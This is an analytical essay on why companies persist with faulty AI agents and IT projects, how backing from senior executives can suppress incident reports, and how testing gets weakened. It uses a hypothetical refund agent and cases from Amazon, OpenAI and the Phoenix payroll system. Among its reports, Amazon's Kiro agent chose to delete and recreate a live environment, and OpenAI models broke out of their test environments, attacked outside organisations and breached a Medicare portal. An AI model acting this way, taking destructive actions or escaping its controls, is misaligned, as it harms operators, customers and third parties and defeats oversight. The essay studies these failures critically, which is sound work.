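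This could be true of AI agents because connecting the refund agent to the courier's records may require help from a department with other priorities, and staff may put little effort into a tool that they expect the company to drop. An executive can settle disputes between departments and pay for repairs. If the executive begins to doubt the project after the first bad month, it may fail for lack of cooperation even though the technology would have worked.

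However, executives also tend to support projects that are going well, and people asked afterwards about a successful project may remember its leaders as more supportive than they were. The association between executive support and success therefore overstates how much support contributes. A sponsor can also fund better identity checks and still require a human to approve every change of email address until the checks work.

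### Agents that keep improving

Persistence is easier to justify for AI agents than for most software because the models behind them improve so quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported 2.5% for the best agent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who decided in October 2025 that agents would remain useless for such work would have been wrong within about a year.

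METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that rate, it grows by nearly 80% in three months and about tenfold in a year. The 50% chance in the example above is invented, but recent progress gives a company reason to expect the next model to be much better than the last.

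Neither measurement covers the reliability a refund agent needs. A model that completes a long task half the time is useful to a programmer who checks the result, but an agent that can change customers' accounts has to resist impostors nearly every time. The Remote Labor Index measures the quality of finished work, not resistance to impostors. A sponsor who relies on these trends still has to show that thieves are taking over fewer accounts.

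More importantly, the company can often keep its option without leaving the agent in live service. A retailer that rents its model from a supplier will be able to use the next model whether or not it ran the last one on customers. It could return the work to human staff for three months, keep a copy of the agent in a test environment and try the new model there when it arrives. If testing costs $20,000 a month, the expected value is

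0.5 × 12 × $100,000 − 3 × $20,000 = $540,000.

This is $90,000 more than leaving the agent running, and no customer loses an account in the meantime. If returning the agent to service takes an extra month, the company gives up $50,000 of expected earnings, but testing is still the better choice. Rapid progress is therefore a stronger reason to continue the project than to leave a faulty agent in charge of accounts.

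A sponsor could correctly reply that an agent or its engineers learn the job from real requests that no tester would think of, but the value of those lessons is limited. In the example, live service would have to raise the chance of success from 50% to at least 57.5% to be worth the additional $90,000, before counting any harm to customers. The company could also learn many of the same lessons by letting the agent propose actions on real requests while a human approves each one.

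Testing is less attractive if the company has already dismissed the human staff. It may then have a reasonable case for keeping a faulty agent, but only because its leaders cut the jobs before they knew whether the agent worked, when they could have waited cheaply by keeping the staff.

### Pay and career risk

The argument so far assumes that the sponsor wants what is best for the company. Agency theory, from economics, drops that assumption. Economists call someone who delegates work the principal and the person who does it the agent, a usage unrelated to AI. The theory applies to a company's board and a sponsor only if the sponsor's interests differ from the company's and the sponsor knows something that the board can't easily find out.

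Suppose the sponsor of the American refund agent privately believes that the next model has only a 5% chance of making it work. Waiting is worthwhile for the company only if the chance is at least 12.5%, so it should stop. But the sponsor expects to lose their job as soon as the company drops the agent, and to be promoted if it succeeds. Continuing is therefore better for the sponsor at almost any chance above zero, and the board won't object as long as it believes the chance is 50%. The sponsor has this incentive without misjudging the agent or needing to feel good about buying it.

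Harrison and Harrell tested the theory in a 1993 laboratory experiment, which Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) describe in *Why Software Projects Escalate*. Participants were more likely to continue a doubtful project when they believed they had private information about its prospects and that stopping would damage their reputation and career. The theory fits software well because outsiders struggle to see how far a project has progressed. A board also can't easily tell whether bad news reflects bad luck or bad management, so a sponsor who reports it honestly may still lose their job.

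### A test on software projects

Keil and colleagues then compared four explanations of escalation on real projects. They asked 1,549 information-systems auditors to describe a troubled project that had kept receiving resources when the auditor thought the company should have stopped or redirected it. They asked another 682 to describe one that had gone smoothly. In all, 579 (26%) replied. The auditors also answered questions about how the main decision-maker had behaved.

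Based on reports from the more experienced auditors, between 30% and 40% of projects escalated to some degree. Escalation lasted 21 months on average. Only 23% of the escalated projects were completed and successful, compared with 84% of the smooth ones.

The table shows how strongly each factor distinguished the two kinds of project, after allowing for project size. An odds ratio of 4 means the odds of escalation were four times as high when the factor was present.

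| Factor | Theory | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker started the project or was closely involved, and repeatedly expressed support | Self-justification (psychological) | 1.15 | 0.48 to 2.76 |
| Stopping would look bad, or others saw the project as the decision-maker's own | Self-justification (social) | 3.57 | 1.52 to 8.40 |
| Decision-maker cited past spending | Prospect theory | 4.17 | 2.11 to 8.21 |
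| Decision-maker's interests conflicted with the company's | Agency theory | 3.65 | 1.16 to 11.50 |
| Decision-maker hid or softened bad news | Agency theory | 7.28 | 2.51 to 21.08 |
| Decision-maker argued that the project was too close to completion to stop | Approach-avoidance theory | 21.34 | 8.06 to 53.81 |

Approach-avoidance theory treats escalation as a contest between reasons to continue, including nearness to the goal, and reasons to stop. Keil and colleagues tested each model on projects they had held back. The approach-avoidance model, based on nearness to completion, correctly identified 72% of escalated projects and 81% of smooth ones. The agency theory model correctly identified 68% and 60%, respectively. The self-justification model correctly identified 87% of escalated projects but only 43% of smooth ones, wrongly classifying the rest of the smooth projects as escalated.

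The comparison probably overstates the importance of nearness to completion. People say that a project has come too far to quit only when someone has suggested quitting, and the auditor had never wanted to stop the projects that went smoothly. The managers of those projects also had less bad news to hide. But a manager can start a project and praise it whether it goes well or badly, so the comparison tests that factor more fairly.

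The first row, which is relevant to AI agents, shows that visible support from a closely involved leader was about as common in smooth projects as in escalated ones. This fits the research on top-management support. But the confidence interval is wide enough to include a substantial effect, and Keil and colleagues warn that an auditor can't observe a need for self-justification directly. The social factor did distinguish escalated projects from smooth ones, but fear of looking bad is hard to separate from fear for one's career.

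Desai and Chulkov doubt that irrational errors could explain such a large share of projects. But the survey counted only projects that an auditor thought the company should have stopped or redirected. The auditors may have been too strict, or managers may have been serving their own interests, but the large share alone doesn't show that the decisions were reasonable for the companies.

### Competition between AI companies

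Competition could have the same effect even if every sponsor were honest with the board. Suppose two AI laboratories each decide whether to pause work on a risky model. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both continue, each gets 2. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to both continuing. Replacing either chief executive would not change the decision unless the new one valued the outcomes differently.

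Events at Anthropic partly fit this description. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, a decision that critics cited in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A promise to pause alone puts a company at a disadvantage when rivals continue. But a leader overconfident in the company's own models might also have dropped it, so the motive is unclear from the decision alone.

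A request by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more informative. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could hold safety talks, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The request makes sense for someone who thinks that companies could be more cautious together than alone. But making it required little of him, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

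Investors add to the pressure. Hof (2026), in *AI safety worries multiply but everyone's still racing full speed ahead*, reported that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Hof wrote that because this was a slowdown, the company's valuation at its planned public offering could be $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion. If slower growth can lower a valuation that much, a chief executive would hesitate to delay a product.

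Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. If leaders share the employees' fears and continue anyway, competition explains their behaviour better than misjudgement does. But the report concerns what staff believe, and the view that commitment biases leaders also predicts that staff will see dangers their leaders discount. The companies had not released these models, and OpenAI had paused some training twice that year, so competition leaves leaders some choice.

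Competition can also work against escalation. *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004) argues that escalation occurs mainly outside unregulated for-profit organisations. A retailer that keeps losing money on its refund agent should eventually lose business to one that doesn't. This pressure is weaker when customers bear the harm, particularly if they never learn that an agent gave someone else access to their account.

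### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations lead to different expectations about what would make a company stop.

| Change | Self-justification | Reasonable persistence | Pay and career risk | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new sponsor takes over | Stops sooner | No change | Stops sooner if the newcomer escapes blame | No change |
| The agent clearly misses a standard set in advance | May still continue | Stops | May continue if the board can't see the result | May continue |
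| The board sees all the sponsor's information | Little change | Little change | Stops sooner | Little change |
| Rivals withdraw their agents | Little change | Little change | Little change | Stops sooner |

The best-known test is to replace the sponsor, and researchers have looked for the effects of such replacements in how banks handle bad loans. But this test can't separate self-justification from career risk, because a newcomer has neither an earlier decision to defend nor a reputation tied to it. Changing how the company pays the original sponsor would be more informative. If the sponsor became willing to stop once a withdrawal no longer threatened a bonus or a job, self-justification would not be needed to explain the persistence.

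Another test is whether a sponsor who is waiting for a better model will restrict the agent's permissions in the meantime. If the sponsor refuses to remove the agent's ability to edit accounts even after several thefts, the prospect of a better model is a poor justification, and the company should ask what it is learning from live service that it couldn't learn with a human approving each change.

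## Whether executive backing suppresses incident reports

A sponsor usually learns what an AI agent has done from other people. At the retailer, if the refund agent gives an account to a thief, the support worker who finds out has to report it, and several managers then have to pass the report up. Executive backing could make all of them less willing to do so, even if the sponsor never asks for silence. Researchers have studied this problem for decades in IT projects, which also tend to have powerful sponsors and faults that outsiders can't see. For AI agents, the main cases come from Amazon and OpenAI.

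### Why staff keep quiet

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the mum effect in 1970, after finding that people pass on bad news less readily than good news, even when they did not cause it. Employees have further reasons to hesitate, because the manager who hears the bad news may blame them for the fault and also decides their pay.

H. Jeff Smith and Mark Keil, who study information systems, adapted a model of whistleblowing to explain when people report a troubled IT project. An employee who notices a problem first judges whether someone ought to report it. The employee then considers whether they are personally responsible for reporting it, which affects how reluctant they are to speak.

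Executive backing could discourage reporting at each step. The support worker may assume that leaders expected a few stolen accounts when they approved the refund agent, and so see nothing to report. Or the worker may think the theft is serious but assume that experts are already watching such a prominent project. A worker who feels responsible may remember that the chief executive praised the agent last week, and stay silent. Only this last worker is afraid, so a promise not to punish anyone would do little to get the other two to report.

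*Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) tested a version of the model in an experiment. The experiment varied how much damage would follow from not reporting a problem and how much wrongdoing the person had seen. The model explained a significant part of the variation in people's reluctance to report.

*The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016), a near-exact replication, supported only part of the model. People again felt more responsible for reporting a problem inside the organisation when they thought someone ought to report it. But those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, the opposite of the original result. Seeing a project as riskier also did not necessarily make people think that its status ought to be reported. Companies usually expect employees to take bad news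 to their own manager, but if these results are right, conscientious employees may find that particularly hard.

Other experiments have asked people whether they would report bad news about a hypothetical project. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) lists the influences these studies found, including the organisation's climate, time pressure, whether the participant was at fault and whether they could shift the blame. The list does not include how strongly a senior executive had backed the project. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, and it is easier to say you would report bad news than to report it to a real manager.

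### How managers soften bad news

Staff can also report a problem but understate its seriousness. Keil and Smith's 2014 review distinguishes withholding, which is deliberately leaving out relevant facts, from misrepresentation, which is misstating a project's condition or the size or cause of a problem. Misrepresentation is the greater concern once a company has a formal incident system. An engineer may have to report the stolen account, but still decides what to enter for the severity and cause.

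The best-known estimate of how often managers bias their status reports comes from a 2007 study by Andrew Snow, Keil and Linda Wallace. Their simulation model drew on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers. It suggested that managers bias 60% of reports on high-risk IT projects, and that the bias is twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so about 40% of all reports would be too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic.

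These figures are rough because Snow and colleagues did not compare real reports with the true state of the projects. The estimate also covers only deliberate bias, and managers can honestly misjudge a project. The pessimistic reports suggest that managers have more than one motive. A manager who wants a bigger budget or an easier deadline may exaggerate a project's problems.

The research closest to executive backing concerns the power of the executive who receives the reports. In a 2009 study, Iacovou, Thompson and Smith surveyed 561 project managers and found that the executive's power, the manager's trust in the executive and the quality of the executive's communication all influenced misreporting. Carrier Management (2014), an insurance trade publication, summarised the research on power as showing that subordinates are less inclined to report accurately the more powerful they think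 a project's leader is. Putting a senior executive in charge of a project may therefore increase misreporting, although companies often do so to make problems more visible.

A project's importance may also bias reports about it. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on government systems, found more bias on projects that were large, important or weakly controlled. An agent that the chief executive has promised to investors is almost always important to the company, and it may be weakly controlled if the company is in a hurry.

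Both surveys are limited because people reported on their own projects and executives were not assigned to projects at random. Powerful executives may be in charge of more difficult projects, which give managers more bad news to soften. Trust and communication also affected reporting, so a powerful sponsor whom staff trust might receive more accurate reports than a weak one they don't trust.

Checking reports doesn't always solve the problem. In a 2014 study, Keil and colleagues interviewed 95 people about nine IT projects in one US state, where an oversight board could cut off a project's money. Some project teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and became defensive in their reports. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and looked harder, which made the teams even more defensive. The team that runs the retailer's refund agent might react the same way if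 a security department treats every incident as proof that the agent should never have been launched.

Universal Credit, a British welfare reform, shows how optimistic reporting can affect a whole programme. The Department for Work and Pensions was replacing six benefits with a single payment, and its minister, Iain Duncan Smith, had championed the reform for years. *Universal Credit: early progress* (National Audit Office, 2013) reported that a 2012 review had found a culture of "good news" reporting, which made it harder to discuss risks openly or challenge decisions. Reviewers also described a "fortress" mentality in the programme team. By the time of the audit, the department had written off £34 million of new IT.

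The minister's strong commitment may have encouraged this culture, but the audit doesn't establish that it did. The National Audit Office also criticised the project's ambitious timetable, weak financial control and lack of a detailed plan for how the new system would work. Any of these can produce optimistic reports. For example, a team without a detailed plan has trouble telling how far behind it is. The case suggests that a good-news culture can develop around a project with a powerful sponsor, but it is weaker evidence that the sponsor causes it.

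### What a leader can learn from silence

A sponsor who hears nothing about stolen accounts may conclude that the refund agent is safe. How reasonable that is depends on how reliably bad news travels. Suppose a report has to pass through four people: the support worker, a team leader, the head of customer service and the product executive. If each of them passes on bad news 80% of the time, the chance that it reaches the chief executive is

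0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

If an incident report must go through four people and each passes it on 70% of the time, it has a 24% chance of reaching the top. A small increase in everyone's reluctance therefore greatly reduces the number of reports that reach the top, even though each person still passes on most of what they receive.

Now suppose the chief executive initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent has a serious fault, and that nobody ever reports a fault that doesn't exist. If bad news has a 41% chance of arriving, a faulty agent will produce silence 59% of the time, while a sound one always will. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of a fault after silence:

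(0.2 × 0.59) ÷ (0.2 × 0.59 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.13.

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of reliability.

| Chance that each person passes on bad news | Chance that it reaches the top | Chance of a serious fault if the top hears nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 66% | 8% |
| 80% | 41% | 13% |
| 70% | 24% | 16% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% |

If everyone in a company reported problems, silence would rule out a serious fault. If 70% do, silence lowers the chance of a serious fault only from 20% to 16%, so a chief executive would be wrong to take it as proof of safety.

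The calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to report, which is unrealistic if they all fear the same sponsor. Suppose everyone always reports in half of companies, while in the other half, where people are afraid, each person reports only 60% of the time. The average reporting rate is still 80%, but bad news reaches the top 100% of the time in the open companies and 13% of the time in the fearful ones. The overall chance is 56%, higher than if people decided independently, but the chief executive of a fearful company would still miss most bad news.

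Repeated faults are also more likely to reach the top. If the agent gives away five accounts and each report has a separate 41% chance of reaching the top, the chance that at least one does is 93%. But the reports may all go to the same head of customer service, who may have decided after the first that the problem was minor, in which case the other four add little. Reports sent by different routes help more, as does an incident database that the chief executive can read directly, although staff still decide what to write in it.

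### When managers don't act on a warning

A project can also fail after warnings reach senior officials. Outside consultants warned of many of the problems that later affected HealthCare.gov, the US government's health-insurance website, before its bad launch in October 2013. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, some senior White House officials heard about the consultants' report in April. Yet lawmakers said they were told as late as September that the project was on track. The officials who knew about the report may have acted on it but failed to fix the site in time.

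Keil and Daniel Robey introduced the term "deaf effect" in 1999, after auditors told them in interviews that managers had ignored their warnings about troubled projects. Some of the auditors had lost their jobs. Later researchers ran experiments to find out which warnings managers ignore.

Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, asked 105 undergraduates to play a project leader who had received a report of serious problems while management was pressing for launch. The students had to decide whether to launch or delay for more testing. Cuellar varied the reporter's credibility and whether reporting such problems was part of the reporter's job. Both affected how relevant the students found the warning, and students who found it relevant were more willing to delay. *The role of a bad news reporter in information technology project escalation* also describes people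 ignoring bad news from someone who lacked credibility or a formal role in reporting it.

The people most likely to notice an agent's faults are at a disadvantage when they report them. A support worker sees the customer who can't log in but wasn't hired to assess AI systems, so a product executive may give more weight to a test engineer who has never spoken to a customer. In his dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, Cuellar (2009) found that managers ignored warnings more often when they saw their surroundings as highly political or had an illusion of control over the project.

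The relationship between the messenger and the manager also affects how the manager responds to a warning. *Collaborative partner or opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) reports two experiments in which a warning came from either a partner or an opponent of the project team. When it came from a partner, participants thought the warning was more relevant, saw more risk in the project and were less willing to continue it. The difference was smaller when the researchers described the possible outcomes as losses.

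*Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* describes a related experiment that tested whether backing from the top makes people listen to internal auditors. Ninety-three accounting students, 78 of whom gave usable answers, imagined that they ran a department at an insurance company and had inherited a prestigious pensions project. In the scenario, an internal auditor told them that the project had serious problems and needed to change direction. The scenario described the auditor to some students as a trusted partner who helped teams succeed, and to others as an opponent who embarrassed them. It also varied whether the executive board personally followed up on the auditor's recommendations or ignored them.

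On average, the board's support made no difference to participants' willingness to continue the project, but whether the auditor was a partner or an opponent made a large difference. Participants' gender, work experience and appetite for risk explained 12% of the variation in willingness, and adding the auditor's relationship to them raised this to 28%. The board's support helped an auditor whom students saw as an opponent, but seemed to make them less willing to listen to a partner. That last result comes from a small group of students with an average of three months' work experience, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

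The students had inherited the project, so they had no earlier decision to defend. Some were still willing to continue it after the warning, so the deaf effect doesn't require self-justification. None of these experiments varied how strongly leaders had backed the project itself, the factor that matters most for AI agents.

### The incidents at Amazon

The most detailed public dispute about how a company records an agent's faults concerns Amazon. In July 2025 Amazon launched Kiro, a coding agent that it uses internally and sells to customers. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leaders pushed employees to use Kiro, set a target of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely.

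In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, stopped working for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding agent, make certain changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which draws on the newspaper's account, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, although AWS normally required it.

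The newspaper reported a second incident, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening.

Amazon rejected this account. It blamed the December event on "user error, not AI error", saying an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

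Amazon also disputed the scale of the event. It said the failure affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of two regions in mainland China, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon said it had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

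A dispute over Amazon's shopping site followed in March 2026, after the site had four high-severity incidents in one week. One stopped customers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. The Financial Times reported that staff prepared a document before a meeting about the problems, in which they described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning the damage spread widely. According to Fortune (2026), they linked the incidents to "Gen-AI assisted changes" and other factors.

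*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says the newspaper saw two versions of the document. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have. It also said that the incidents did not involve AWS, that the meeting was a routine weekly review and that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It noted that the Financial Times had corrected some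 of its initial claims.

Amazon's reply and the first version of the document could both be right, because the reply was about outages during one week and the deleted phrase concerned a pattern over several months. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice has also made an AI-assisted change, even if no AI wrote any code. Settling the matter would require the incident records since the third quarter, which Amazon has not published.

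### Assigning a cause

The December event had at least two causes. The engineer's role carried permissions broad enough for the agent to delete the environment, and the agent chose to do that instead of making a less drastic repair. An engineer could therefore truthfully enter either "user error" or "AI error" in an incident report.

If an incident report lists permissions as the cause, the company tightens access, but if it lists the agent's judgement, the company may restrict agents elsewhere. Amazon's new peer-review rule was a sensible response to either cause, because a second person could catch both a bad decision by the agent and overly broad permissions. But if reports regularly list "user error" as the cause, executives who read the totals will conclude that employees need training, not that the agent makes poor decisions.

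Amazon's claim of coincidence is more plausible than it may sound, partly because of its usage target. If AI tools assist with 80% of changes to a company's systems, they will be involved in about 80% of the outages those changes cause, even if they are no more dangerous than people working alone. Amazon's target was for weekly use, not the share of changes, but wider use still makes a tool's involvement in an incident weaker evidence that the tool is at fault.

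Comparing incident rates would be more informative. Suppose a company makes 10,000 AI-assisted changes that lead to 40 incidents, and 5,000 unassisted changes that lead to 10. The rates are 0.4% and 0.2%. This difference would be a warning even if every report listed "user error" as the cause, though the company would still have to check whether engineers had used AI for harder changes. To calculate the rates, it needs to record whether AI was involved separately from the suspected cause.

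The 80% target gives managers a motive to avoid blaming AI for incidents, since doing so may require their engineers to use the tool less. But there is no public evidence that anyone at Amazon changed the stated cause of an incident for this reason. Nobody outside the company knows who deleted the reference or why. An employee may have wanted to protect a project that leaders supported, or a reviewer may have checked the incidents and found the claim wrong.

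Some of the press reporting is evidence against suppression. Staff wrote the reference in the first place, and AWS posted an internal post-mortem on the December event. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shopping site's infrastructure, also acknowledged the problem in a note, according to documents that CNBC obtained and Roytburg describes. He originally wrote that the company had not fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site. An executive who wanted to keep AI out of the discussion would be unlikely to write that.

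Amazon's public statements are also weak evidence about its internal reports. The company sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to defend the tool in public, however frankly its engineers discuss it internally. Chief executive Andy Jassy had also told employees in June 2025 that the company would need fewer people because of efficiency gains from AI. Admitting soon afterwards that AI tools needed more human supervision would be awkward, but that alone doesn't show that anyone altered an incident report.

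### Warnings at OpenAI

The New York Times reported in September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries part of the article, says the executives told them the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. Its models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

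The New York Times saw the emails, which makes this stronger evidence than an unnamed employee's memory. OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported issues, according to an automated summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

If the account is accurate, this is the deaf effect rather than the mum effect, because the warning reached people who could act on it and they did not, citing a release date. A release date is a form of executive commitment, so this case comes closer than Amazon's to showing that commitment changed how leaders responded. It still gives little support to self-justification as the explanation, because executives who feared falling behind competitors would have given the same answer even if they were not defending an earlier decision.

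It is also unclear whether the executives would have acted without a release date. Independent security researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI had initially disregarded bugs they reported, including one that let them read employees' internal communications. Those bugs were not directly connected with the tests, but a company that is generally slow to respond to security warnings might have ignored the two employees anyway. The account does not establish that the monitoring the two employees wanted would have prevented the later attacks.

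In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delay has not been linked to executive backing. Someone at OpenAI may have reported the breach immediately and lawyers may then have spent weeks deciding what to tell the government, or the company may have taken months to discover what its agent had done. Leaders may also have wanted to protect the agent's reputation. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know when the first employee noticed the breach, when an executive heard of it and who decided when to tell Australia. A long delay between an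 executive hearing of the breach and the company telling Australia would point to a problem with disclosure, not with employees' willingness to report.

### Why more reports can be a good sign

Executive backing doesn't always stop staff from raising concerns. Employees at OpenAI wrote to their executives, and staff at Meta posted internal warnings about AI agents. But these cases are not a fair sample, because journalists can report a warning only if someone gave it and someone disclosed it. Cases in which staff kept quiet may never reach the press.

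Counting incident reports doesn't show whether executive backing suppresses them. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared medication errors in eight hospital units and found more detected errors in units whose nurses rated their managers' leadership more highly. Edmondson had expected the best-led teams to make the fewest errors. The rates of detected errors differed about tenfold between the highest and lowest units.

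Edmondson thought that people in the better-led units were more willing to discuss mistakes. To check, a second researcher, who did not know the error rates, interviewed staff and ranked the units by openness. The ranking closely matched the number of detected errors. Some of the error data came from reviews of patients' records rather than from nurses volunteering information, but openness still seemed to affect how many errors came to light. The study covered only eight units, too few to rule out that some really did make more mistakes.

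The same problem would affect a comparison between AI agents. Suppose one agent makes 20 serious mistakes in a month and its team reports 18, while another makes 40 and its team reports 10. An executive who looks only at the reported totals would worry more about the safer agent. If the company then rewarded teams for having few incidents, the first team might learn to report less, and the figures would improve without the agent becoming safer.

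Edmondson's study also suggests that good leaders can increase reporting, so executive backing need not reduce it. A sponsor who visibly supports the refund agent could also thank people for finding its faults and pay engineers to fix them. Support staff might then report more, because they would expect the faults to be fixed. But the nurses rated how their managers led the unit, not how strongly those managers had backed a particular drug or machine, and a leader who runs a team well can still be unreceptive to criticism of a favourite project.

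No published study appears to have measured how leaders' endorsement of an AI agent affects the number or accuracy of incident reports about it. A company could measure this if it could count faults without relying on staff reports. The retailer, for example, could call a random sample of customers whose email addresses the refund agent had changed and ask whether they had requested the change. It could then check how many of the stolen accounts appeared in incident reports, and what severity and cause staff recorded for them.

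If the retailer announced its usage target in some regions a few months before others, it could compare the share of thefts that were reported in each region before and after the announcement. A larger fall in that share in the regions with the target would suggest that the target had discouraged reporting. If the number of reports fell but the share of thefts reported did not, the agent would be giving away fewer accounts.

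## Whether executive backing weakens testing

Even if nobody reports a stolen account, the retailer could still find the fault by testing the refund agent. Testing depends less on one employee's courage than reporting does, but the sponsor, or someone who works for the sponsor, often sets the schedule, the scope and the pass mark. The retailer can therefore run the test on schedule, get a genuine score and still learn very little about whether the agent is safe.

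### Four ways to weaken a test

Suppose the retailer plans to test the agent with 500 requests from impostors. Half of the impostors are clumsy, and the other half are well informed, with the customer's order number and postcode. The agent passes if it gives away no more than two accounts. In fact, it always refuses clumsy impostors but gives well-informed ones the account 2% of the time. It would give away an average of five accounts in the full test, and it has a 12% chance of passing.

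Testers may get less time. If they can run only 100 requests before launch, with the same mix of impostors and the same maximum failure rate, the agent passes only if it gives away no accounts. Its chance of passing rises to 36% because a small test can easily miss an uncommon fault.

A hurried team might also narrow the test by using only clumsy requests, because well-informed ones take longer to write. This agent would then pass no matter how many requests the team ran.

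Someone may change the pass mark after seeing the results. If the agent gives away four accounts, the sponsor could argue that human staff do no better and raise the limit to five. With that limit, the agent has a 62% chance of passing.

The table adds a safer agent, which gives accounts to well-informed impostors only 0.4% of the time.

| Test | Chance that the faulty agent passes | Chance that the safer agent passes |
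|---|---|---|
| Full test, limit of two accounts | 12% | 92% |
| 100 requests, limit of zero | 36% | 82% |
| Clumsy impostors only | 100% | 100% |
| Full test, limit of five accounts | 62% | Over 99% |

Shortening the test makes the safer agent more likely to fail, so a sponsor who cared only about getting a pass would not always do it. A short test may simply reflect haste. Raising the limit after a bad score is better evidence of favouritism because it can only help the agent, although the original limit may have been too strict.

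Finally, the company may replace the safety measure with a measure of usage or satisfaction. The retailer could report that 94% of customers were happy with the agent, but that figure may include thieves who got into customers' accounts. If the retailer emails its survey to the address on the account, a thief may answer it, and would probably report being satisfied.

Usage is a worse substitute, because leaders can raise it by ordering people to use the tool. If the retailer's managers have to send half of all conversations through the agent, staff can meet the target by sending it questions about opening hours. Amazon's target for its coding tool counted weekly use, so an engineer could meet it with one trivial request a week. High usage under such a target shows that staff are complying, but not that the tool is useful or safe.

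### The Phoenix pay system

Official inquiries into failed IT systems describe weakened testing in more detail than press reports about AI do, because investigators can read internal emails and test records. One of the most thorough inquiries examined Phoenix, a payroll system that the Canadian government launched in 2016 to pay 290,000 employees. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes how three executives at the department in charge of government pay ran the project.

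In 2012 IBM, the main contractor, told the department that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and introduce. The approved budget was C$155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the executives removed or deferred more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, and decided not to test some others. They also cut the time between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two, which left less time to learn from the first.

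The department had planned to pilot Phoenix in one department while the old system kept paying people. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix had major defects and was unstable, and they couldn't reschedule it without delaying the launch. Pilots are meant to find such problems, and this one would have shown how far Phoenix was from being ready.

The department ran other tests, but they did little to stop the launch. The auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions the department had said it needed and found that 30 of the 111 were missing when staff began using Phoenix. Of the other 81, 20% had failed their tests, and the department did not retest them. It also never tested Phoenix as a whole. Four departments that helped with the final tests told the auditors that the criteria for passing were unclear and that people recorded results inconsistently.

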